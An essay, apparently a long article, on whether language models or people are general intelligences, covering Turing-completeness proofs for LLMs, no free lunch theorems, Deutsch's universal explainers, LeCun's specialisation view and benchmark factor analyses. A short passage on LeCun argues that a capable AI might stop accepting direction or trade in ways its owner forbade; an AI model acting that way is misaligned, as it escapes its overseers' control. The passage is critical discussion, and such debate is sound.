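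1. Ordinary software fetched the prompt for state A and inserted the 1 from position 42. The prompt began with worked examples of if-then statements and ended with one for the model to complete.
2. The model worked out which branch applied, and replied that the next state was A, the symbol to write was 1 and the position should go up by one.
3. The software picked these instructions out of the reply by matching simple patterns. It updated the memory, so the head was now at position 43, and began again.

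Schuurmans could prove that the simulation worked without running any long computations. The model could receive only a small number of different prompts, at most one for each entry in the table, so he could check its replies one by one. If they were all correct, the system could run any program.

The software, though, stored the tape, ran the loop, and did the adding and subtracting. Schuurmans kept the software too simple to be universal without the memory and the model, but the model did so little that a table of 30 entries could have replaced it.

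The following year, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed most of this machinery. They used a Lag system, a kind of computer from the 1960s that repeatedly changes a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. If the rules copy the first symbol to the end, ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB. A language model also adds text to the end of a string, so a model that can apply the rules can act as the Lag system.

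The symbols on this carousel represent the Turing machine's tape, with a mark on one of them to show the position of the head. To move the mark left, the model reads a plain symbol followed by a marked one and adds a marked copy of the plain symbol to the end of the string. No equally direct rule moves the mark right, because the model replaces only the first symbol of the pair. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by sending two signals round the string at different speeds until the slower one reached the correct position. For a string of *n* symbols, a move to the left takes 2*n* steps, but most moves to the right take *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, those figures are 200 and 980,400 steps.

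The Lag system for the 15-state machine has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols instead of one, but the string could not grow without them. Schuurmans and colleagues found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly, with the model set to give the same reply each time. They concluded that the model, run this way, was already a general-purpose computer.

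Running it this way is unusual because each reply goes at the end of the entire string instead of right after the text the model has just read. A program still has to store the string and feed it to the model two symbols at a time, but the model no longer needs separate software to interpret its replies or update the tape. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the demonstration with a version of Llama 4 after cutting the number of rules to 1,857.

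### What has to grow

Longer problems need more memory, and recent theorems differ on which part of the system has to supply it. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer's size and precision can stay fixed if its context window, the text it can read at once, is long enough. The window has to grow with the memory a computation uses, not the time it takes. For example, solving a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse may take a huge number of moves, but the solver only has to remember where the boxes are now. Li and Wang treated the window as a queue, much like the carousel. They assumed hard attention and a formula that recalculates how the network represents the distance between tokens whenever the window gets longer.

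Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token at least a little weight, and they round numbers to 16 or even 8 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, kept both features but let the network's depth and width grow. Each grows only with the logarithm of the longest running time allowed, so doubling that time adds a roughly constant amount to each. They calculated that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for about 10³⁸ tokens. If the model can summarise its working and continue from the summary alone, the size of the network depends on the memory needed instead of the running time.

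Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single, unchanging transformer with fixed precision isn't Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought, and can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length. The codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and attention to one token among a great many rounds to zero.

Qiao and colleagues showed that, even with unlimited precision, changing one earlier token in an input of length *n* can change the output of a network with *L* layers by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. With two layers, the part that depends on *n* is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. Changing one digit in a sum always changes the answer, so on a long enough sum the network can't keep any fixed margin between its scores for the right next token and the runner-up.

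| Result | What has to grow with the problem | Attention | Turing-complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Context window and precision | Hard | Yes |
| Li and Wang | Context window, with recalculated distances | Hard | Yes |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Context window, depth and width, and precision very slightly | Softmax | Yes, with a larger network for each higher limit |
| Qiao and colleagues, single transformer with fixed precision | Only the text it reads and writes | Softmax | No |
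| Qiao and colleagues, transformer with memory and tools | External memory | Softmax | Yes |

Li and Wang's theorem is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' because Li and Wang allow the distance codes to change and use hard attention. The last row also fits Schuurmans's 2023 experiment. A language model in a loop with a memory can run any program, and many AI agents are now built roughly this way.

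### If universality is cheap

Rule 110 is a simple rule for updating an endless row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise becomes 1. A single 1 in a row of 0s grows to 11, then 111, then 1101. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is Turing-complete. He found patterns that travel along the row and collide, and showed that they can carry out a computation with the right starting row.

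If a general AI is just a system that can run any program, then the cellular automaton Rule 110 is a general AI, even though nobody thinks it is intelligent. Some starting row would make it run a chess program, and if a computer can simulate a brain, another starting row would make it do that too, extremely slowly. But all the skill would come from whoever worked out the starting row.

Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram language model can simulate any Turing machine if it runs the way Gemini did. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts the next symbol from the last three, and it is far too crude to hold a conversation. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that even untrained networks with random weights can be universal. They trained a separate code to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs and outputs for the random network, and above a certain size the network applied all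 1,857 rules correctly. The trained code may account for some of this result, but the network's random weights never changed.

Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that training makes a language model more programmable, meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that gets it to do what they want, but isn't what makes it universal. This explains well why a trained model is useful and a random one isn't. However, programmability comes in degrees, so it fits the degree view rather than the universal-computer view.

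They also argued that when a language model fails at a task, the cause isn't a lack of basic computing power, because some prompt would have produced the right behaviour. That is true in principle, but the same argument applies to Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton that is also a universal computer.

If universality is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, that rules out a pocket calculator, but almost every phone and laptop meets the condition, apart from the limits on its memory. Only a stronger kind of universality would distinguish a general AI from a laptop.

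### Learning any computable function

The best argument for universal learning is that any learning method a computer can follow is itself a program, so a system that can run any program can run any such method. Li and Wang similarly point out that a transformer of fixed size could carry out universal search, a procedure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Universal search runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes a check. It will eventually solve any problem that has a checkable solution.

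Universal search is hardly what people mean by learning, because it can be extremely slow. It takes at most a constant number of times as long as the best program for the job, but that constant roughly doubles with every extra bit in the program. If the best program is 100 bits long, the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long.

Proofs about what transformers can compute don't show that training would find the right weights either. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge this, and note that transformers are hard to train on some simple tasks that involve tracking states. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying numbers and backtracking. Models that summarised their working could reliably solve very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once their working became too long. Larger models did better. Computing with more precise numbers made almost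 no difference, although earlier theorems suggested that it should. The experiment supports Brösamle and Eckstein's more realistic assumptions, but it covers only one task.

Eran Malach proved in 2024 that even very simple models that predict the next token can learn any efficiently computable function if their training examples show every intermediate step. But someone who can supply all those steps usually already has a program for the task.

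Taken literally, universal learning is impossible for a computer, because no single program can learn every computable series. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that learns to predict the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, there is a series in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. A computer can generate this series by running the program and reversing its predictions, so the series is computable, but the program gets every digit wrong. Hassabis's claim therefore has to mean something weaker, perhaps that for each computable function, some version of the architecture could learn it from suitable data.

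### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch makes a much stronger claim about people in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He defines an explanation as an account of what exists, what it does, and how and why. Good explanations are hard to change without spoiling them. The Greeks explained winter as the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, which also explains why Australia has summer when Europe has winter. If we changed the tilt in this explanation, it would predict the wrong seasons.

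Deutsch argues that people can create explanations without limit because of what he calls a jump to universality, in which a small improvement to a system suddenly gives it unlimited reach. Number systems are one of his examples. Someone who counts with tally marks needs a thousand marks for a thousand sheep. Roman numerals are shorter, but very large numbers need new symbols. We can write any whole number with ten symbols whose value depends on their position, even though people may have adopted such systems only to make everyday sums easier. Another of his examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a machine to calculate mathematical tables and then realised that a programmable version could do any calculation.

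According to Deutsch, such jumps happen only in digital systems. Small errors build up in a long process, and a digital system can correct them by returning each value to the nearest allowed value. When each copy is made from the previous one, analogue copies get steadily worse, but even the hundredth copy of a text can be perfect.

Deutsch thinks human evolution included a jump of this kind. Our ancestors may have used their ability to explain things only for toolmaking or customs, but the same ability later produced physics. He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that no being could understand something that people never could. If an alien's theory were too long or complicated for us, we could use computers to add speed and memory, as we already use pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, part of the world would be beyond explanation for us, and Deutsch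 considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

He applies the argument to AI in the same book and in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. The laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, so AGI must be possible. In his view, nobody had built one because nobody understood how people create new explanations, and faster computers or better chess programs would bring us no closer. An AGI would be a person, with its own ideas and aims. It might think faster than we do, but what it could understand would not differ in kind from what we can.

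This gives Deutsch an answer to the objection about Rule 110. Rule 110 runs whatever someone puts in its starting row, but an explainer has to come up with ideas that nobody gave it. A universal computer could run a program that creates explanations, but it doesn't come with one. Being able to explain anything is therefore a stronger property than being able to run any program, and simple systems that have only the weaker property don't count against the stronger one.

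### What would count as a universal explainer

The argument about pencil and paper is less convincing than it looks. Extra memory helps someone carry out more steps, but that isn't the same as understanding. The clerk with the rulebook could check a thousand-page proof line by line and finish with no idea why the theorem is true. Deutsch can reply that the clerk would understand it after enough study, but this assumes what he needs to prove. It also isn't superstitious to think that some true explanations might be beyond people, since a dog can't understand tides even though they have an ordinary explanation.

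His examples of jumps to universality also have clear boundaries, so we can say exactly what each system is universal for. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the square root of 2 exactly. Universal computers can compute everything that is computable, and Turing showed that some things aren't. Nobody has a comparable description of everything that has an explanation, so we can't tell whether human abilities cover all of it or just a large part.

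*The Universality Misconception in AI*, a short online critique of Deutsch, argues that people are at the high end of a continuum, very general but not universal. It also objects to the idea that any limited set of abilities is worthless compared with universal explanation, since a system that diagnoses diseases well would still be useful after someone built an AGI. Deutsch could accept that such a system is useful and still say that it isn't a person. But his argument doesn't rule out the kind of being the critique describes, one that can create many new explanations but not all.

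Explanatory universality has no test that would help settle this. Schuurmans and colleagues could show that Gemini was computationally universal by checking 2,027 cases, because the rest followed by proof. No list of cases would show that a person or a machine was universal in explanation. If someone fails to understand quantum mechanics after years of trying, Deutsch can say that they lost interest or needed a better teacher, and if they succeed, they have still understood only one more thing. If a language model produced a new scientific theory, people could still disagree about whether it had created an explanation or only rearranged old ones.

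Deutsch doesn't think a test of behaviour could settle whether a program is a general AI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he criticises Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, because the judge has to decide without any explanation of how the machine works. He would rather judge a program by understanding how it creates ideas. That position is consistent, but he also says that people who can't program something haven't understood it, and he accepts that nobody knows how to program a universal explainer.

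## The view that no finite mind is general

LeCun believes that people are good at a small set of tasks and don't notice the rest, whereas Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues give the fullest statement of the specialisation view in a February 2026 paper. They argue that human ability is specialised and that the usual definitions of AGI fail. They want researchers to give up on generality as a goal and aim for machines that learn useful new tasks quickly.

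### Why people seem general

People give two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning a journey, walking over rough ground or picturing a room from another angle. The other is that a person can learn almost any trade, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them judge generality by human tasks and then call humans general for doing those tasks.

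People who hold this view argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive. Walking feels easier than chess, but it is much harder to program. This mismatch, called Moravec's paradox, suggests that a task can feel easy because we evolved to do it, not because it is simple.

Their main example is chess. They ask of Carlsen, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" and answer that he is good only compared with other people. Computers play far better, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun likewise says that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget wouldn't be able to beat us at chess.

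The example shows that people play chess far below the best possible level, but they can still play it. Carlsen learned the game, can explain his plans and beats nearly everyone, while the gadget can do nothing but play chess. The argument works only if a general system must be able to reach a very high level at everything, a much stricter standard than Hassabis had in mind.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis's charge that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They accept the distinction but say that people have neither kind, because of the practical limits LeCun had already pointed out. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write.

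### Their case against the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to set a possible goal, to be consistent, and to give researchers a clear way to measure progress. They find that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one of these requirements.

| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across all computable environments | Infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in so many |
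| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general (and too narrow a goal as well) |
| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | Inconsistent, because Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Untestable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

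The same table lists OpenAI's definition a second time, credited to Morris and colleagues. That entry rejects the definition as inconsistent because economically valuable work is only part of all work.

The complaint about inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". The test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed would measure the same abilities under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues expected this reply, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of people as general may settle for imitating them. That is a reasonable worry about where research is heading, but it isn't a reason to distrust the test's scores.

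They instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal. A system has SAI if it can learn to outdo people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's measure, except that they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark. They also don't expect a single system to master everything at once, and would rather use separate AIs for tasks such as protein folding and laundry folding.

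SAI has trouble with their third requirement. Suppose one system learns a language in a day and a board game in a month, and another system does the reverse. To decide which adapts faster, we have to decide how much weight to give each task. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks by asking for "utility", but they leave utility undefined and call the exact definition largely separate from their argument. Without a definition, the measure has no fixed set of tasks. Also, many people would call a machine an AGI if it could learn to beat people at anything people do.

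### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also make a mathematical argument based on the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. These theorems are about learners that must generalize beyond the examples they have seen.

Suppose a hotel guest wants to know which positions of two bedside switches turn on a lamp. The guest tries three of the four combinations, and the lamp stays off each time.

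| Switches | What the guest has seen | First rule that fits | Second rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | Off | Off | Off |
| Only the left one up | Off | Off | Off |
| Only the right one up | Off | Off | Off |
| Both up | Not tried yet | Off | On |

The lamp may be broken, or it may need both switches up. There are 16 possible rules for two switches and a lamp, because each of the four combinations can give either result. Whatever happens in the first three trials, two rules will still fit, and they will disagree about the fourth combination. If all 16 rules are equally likely, the guest can't predict the fourth result better than chance. A guest who always expects more of the same will be right under eight rules and wrong under eight, and so will a guest who always expects a change.

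In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof that, for any number of inputs, if every function is equally likely, the answers a learner has already seen carry no information about the rest. Every learner therefore gets, on average, half of the unseen cases wrong when there are two possible answers, and 90% wrong when there are ten, as in reading handwritten digits.

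In another version of the theorem, which doesn't take an average, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly even though a different learner would do it perfectly. This resembles Putnam's argument about the series that reverses every prediction, and it supports LeCun's claim that no system can solve every problem. Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems need some specialisation.

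Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. But this assumes that every task needs its own share, whereas a child who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book.

### Counting the functions that a system misses

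LeCun's claim that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all functions is easy to check by counting. Recording any rule for the hotel lamp's two switches takes four bits, one for each combination of switch positions. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, and therefore the number of bits.

A picture made of 5 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 50 binary inputs, so there are 2^50 possible pictures, or about 1.1 × 10^15. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of these pictures needs a separate answer for each one. At one bit per answer, a full list of answers takes about 140 terabytes, which a data centre could store. For a picture of 20 by 20 squares, the list would take about 10^120 bits, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

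A system with too little memory for the whole list can represent only some of the functions, and each missing bit halves the share it can represent. If its memory is 20 bits too small for the 50-square pictures, it can represent at most one function in a million. For any input as rich as ordinary eyesight, a brain falls short by far more than 20 bits, so LeCun is right about the fraction.

However, nearly all of the missing functions have no pattern. A function such as "Are more than half the squares black?" fits in a sentence, but most have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which looks like the record of 10^15 coin tosses. At most about one in 500,000 can be described in at least 20 fewer bits. Lattimore and Hutter consider such problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses, and being unable to solve them seems to be no loss.

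The counting argument shows that human ability has enormous gaps, but they consist almost entirely of noise. The chess example shows a gap in something people care about, but it is only one game. To show that people are narrow in a way that matters, LeCun would need many worthwhile tasks that have a pattern but that people can't learn even with help. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do much better than we do, but some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues.

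### Why learning works anyway

The averaging version of the theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is strange, because it makes a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the theorems, taken at face value, would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience of learning.

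Lattimore and Hutter give more weight to functions with shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter did with environments. Suppose that in the hotel the program for "the lamp never comes on" is one bit shorter than the program for "the lamp comes on when both switches are up". The first rule then gets twice the weight of the second, so a guest who predicts the lamp will stay off has a two-in-three chance of being right.

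They proved that under such weights some learner will always do better than chance if there are enough inputs. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also describe a better method, picking the simplest function that fits all the examples. This method makes few mistakes when the true function is simple and the examples are varied. But no computer can carry it out exactly, for the same reason that none can calculate Legg and Hutter's score.

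LeCun, however, told Manyika that any measure of complexity will count a tiny number of things as simple and almost everything else as random. So a learner that prefers simple functions is a specialist in simple functions. Lattimore and Hutter agree that the preference is a bias, but they call it a universal one because it doesn't favour any particular kind of pattern. The same preference could help with weather records, melodies and handwriting. Both sides accept that such a learner would fail on most functions and succeed on structured ones, so they disagree about whether to call it general.

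Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the problems people face really are simple (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). They found that real collections of data were highly compressible, which patternless data almost never is. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks did well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

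They found a similar bias toward simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from formulas such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even an untrained version of the older GPT-2, with random weights, tended to produce repetitive sequences.

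Goldblum and colleagues concluded that one flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can handle many different subjects, and that the no free lunch theorems shouldn't count as an argument against building one. Their experiments are good evidence that a network doesn't need a separate design for each subject, but weaker evidence about problems in general, because all the data came from subjects that people had thought worth recording.

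Goldfeder and colleagues also give evidence for specialisation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built and trained it to do this. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers have replaced separate designs for text, images and tables. These findings are compatible because two networks with the same architecture can specialise in different tasks. Hassabis's claim was about the architecture, while the advice to build separate AIs for proteins and laundry is about the trained systems.

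### What memory and tools add

A finite system can also use external resources. Goldblum and colleagues suggest giving transformers external memory and variable thinking time, and the proofs of Turing-completeness show how much a growing memory can matter.

People have long used such help. LeCun recalls that people could once make a career in mathematics by filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do much better. He offers this as evidence that people are bad at many things, but people also built the computers. Someone with the $30 gadget can play better chess than Carlsen. Whether chess is a blind spot depends on whether we judge people alone or people with the tools they have made.

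Tools don't remove the limits found by counting. Doubling a system's memory lets it store an arbitrary function with only one more input, so doubling it to 280 terabytes would raise the limit from 50 squares to 51.

A finite mind also has limited time. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which searched for answers to any problem whose solutions it could check. LeCun and Manyika discuss why it wasn't as general as its name suggested. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years for the 20 cities. Mathematicians have found much better methods than checking every trip, but no one has proved that any of them is fast in every case.

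### Representing a function and learning it

A system can represent a function if some setting of its memory or weights makes it give all the right answers. It can learn the function only if it can find such a setting from the examples and in the time it has. Similarly, a pianist may be physically able to play a sonata that she has never heard and couldn't work out from a few bars.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a learner fails on a very simple function. The inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the right answer is always the first digit. Suppose the learner sees the first eight strings in numerical order. They all begin with 0, so the answer is 0 every time, and the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0". The learner then gets all eight remaining strings wrong, although it could easily have represented the right rule. If someone had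 chosen the training examples by tossing a coin, it would probably have seen strings of both kinds and avoided the mistake. (With strings this short, the simplest rule can depend on the programming language, but that problem goes away in larger versions.)

A learner also needs enough examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard formula for how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on the ones it has already seen. If the rule's shortest program is K bits long and the learner has seen *n* randomly chosen examples, then with 99% confidence:

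**Extra error on new cases ≤ √((K × ln 2 + ln 100) / 2*n*)**

For a rule of 1,000 bits, about 140,000 examples are enough to keep the extra error below 5 percentage points. For a patternless function of 50 inputs, K is about 1.1 × 10^15, and the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^17 examples, more than a hundred times the number of possible input combinations. A learner with that many examples would have seen nearly every case, so it could look up the answers instead of predicting them.

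Even for a simple function, a low error rate may not be enough. A door with 50 switches might open for only one combination. The rule is short, since the combination takes only 50 bits to write down. But a learner that tries a million combinations at random will almost certainly find that none of them works. "The door never opens" then fits everything it has seen and is correct for all but one of the roughly 10^15 combinations, but it doesn't help anyone open the door. Trying every combination at a thousand a second would take about 36,000 years.

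A system could learn some functions in an afternoon from a few thousand examples, but others would require more time or memory than the universe could supply, so a real system can't always meet Hassabis's condition of "enough time and memory (and data)". His claim about what an architecture could learn in theory may still be true, but we can't use it to predict which functions a real system will learn.

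### What the limits leave of the other views

The no free lunch theorems count against the idea of a universal learner, but not against the claim that a machine can run any program, because running a program doesn't involve guessing. An architecture could still represent any computable function if it had enough memory, and learn the functions whose patterns are simple enough for the available data and time. What counts as simple enough depends on the system's resources, so learning ability comes in degrees even among equally universal systems.

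The theorems don't refute the degree view either, but they are another reason to weight some problems more than others when measuring intelligence. If we weighted every function equally, a dog, a physicist and a coin toss would all score the same on unseen cases.

### LeCun on what machines will want

Despite these limits, LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He objects only to calling that general intelligence. He also doesn't expect such machines to take over. He separates intelligence from the wish to dominate and, according to The Decoder, has argued that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than they are. Fridman, introducing an earlier interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), summarised LeCun as believing that AGI will come one day, will be good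 and won't escape human control.

Intelligence may not produce a wish to dominate, but it doesn't follow that machines will stay under control. A machine could have that wish for another reason, for instance because someone gave it that goal. LeCun therefore also has to assume that people can give machines the goals they intend.

He described AI systems as a staff of research assistants who may be better at research than the people directing them. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika, because people use these tools to help themselves and so will decide what the tools work on. He compared the relationship to that of a supervisor and a PhD student, except that the student is supposed to become independent. This describes how people intend to use AI, but it doesn't explain why a more capable assistant would keep accepting direction. Specialisation wouldn't guarantee obedience either,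 since a system that could only trade shares might still trade in ways its owner had forbidden.

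## Does measured ability form one scale or show a threshold?

If general intelligence comes in degrees, a better AI model should be somewhat better at most tasks, and models should improve gradually. If a system either has generality or lacks it, models should at some point change in kind, much as Deutsch thinks our ancestors did. If every system is a specialist, each model should be strong at some tasks and weak at others, so no single score would describe it well.

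Developers have run hundreds of language models through the same benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers), so researchers can look for all of these patterns. Even Rule 110 can run any program, so that ability wouldn't raise a system's scores. A jump in scores would have to come from a stronger kind of universality, such as an ability to learn or explain anything.

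### One factor or several

Researchers look for a general factor in benchmark scores much as Spearman looked for *g*. One common method, principal component analysis, takes a weighted sum of each model's scores, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variance (the differences between models). The share captured depends on how strongly the tests correlate, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (scores rise and fall exactly together). If every pair among four tests correlates at 0.9, the sum captures (1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4, or about 92%, of the variance. If the tests are unrelated, it captures only 25%, no more than a single test would.

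An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word in models of the GPT-3 generation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, so improving one ability may have harmed another. But the sample was small, and the three factors fitted the scores rather poorly.

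In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample and found one strong general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They warned that the general factor may have looked stronger than it was because none of their tests covered spatial ability.

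More recent studies also found one dominant factor. They include Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
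| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor (66%) and a weaker one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One main component (90%) |
| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One main component (about half) and a possible second |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. All of them may also overstate how closely the abilities are linked. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Similarly, a sample of early and recent models will show strong correlations if developers have improved everything over time. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same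 category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but cautioned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

Krakauer tried to reduce this problem by analysing models from each period separately, using four benchmarks. The main component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. He suggests that models may be growing more specialised. But the last group contains only four models, and with so few, the main component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy to separate the leading models, which weakens correlations.

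### What a general factor leaves out

Models scored higher on the possible second component in Epoch's analysis if they were good at using a computer to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known interest in coding.

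Epoch AI describes two ways the main component could have arisen. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding doesn't seem to have brought equal gains in mathematics. In that world, a language model would be a collection of separate abilities, which is closer to LeCun's picture than to the degree view.

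Haznitrama and colleagues found uneven abilities even though their factor analysis gave a single factor. They gave ten models, mostly from 2025, three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but some still did badly when they saw the boxes only as pictures. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information.

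Eight of the ten models showed no sign of doing worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. Still, the models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. Models can therefore differ from each other mainly along one scale and still have quite different strengths and weaknesses from ours. The comparison included only 11 people, however, and newer models may behave differently.

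The number of factors also depends on the data researchers use and how they analyse it. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) looked at 858 individual questions and described the results with three factors, for mathematics, everyday common sense and resisting popular misconceptions, but the researchers chose that number themselves. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results as a sign that researchers haven't yet met the conditions for this kind of analysis, including a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities.

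### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few models have taken all the same tests, because developers stop using benchmarks that have become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still combines their results, much as a teacher could compare a class that took an easy exam with a class that took a hard one. If ten pupils took both exams, their results would show how much harder the second one was, and the teacher could then place every pupil on one scale.

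Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

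According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

The arrival of reasoning models is a natural place to look for a threshold, because intermediate steps greatly extend what a transformer can compute. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had 130. That was most of a year's progress at the earlier rate, so there was a visible step. But GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason in this way, reached 137.6 only five months later. The more lasting change was that progress sped up. (Older models could already write out their working when users asked, so this wasn't a switch from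 no intermediate steps to many.)

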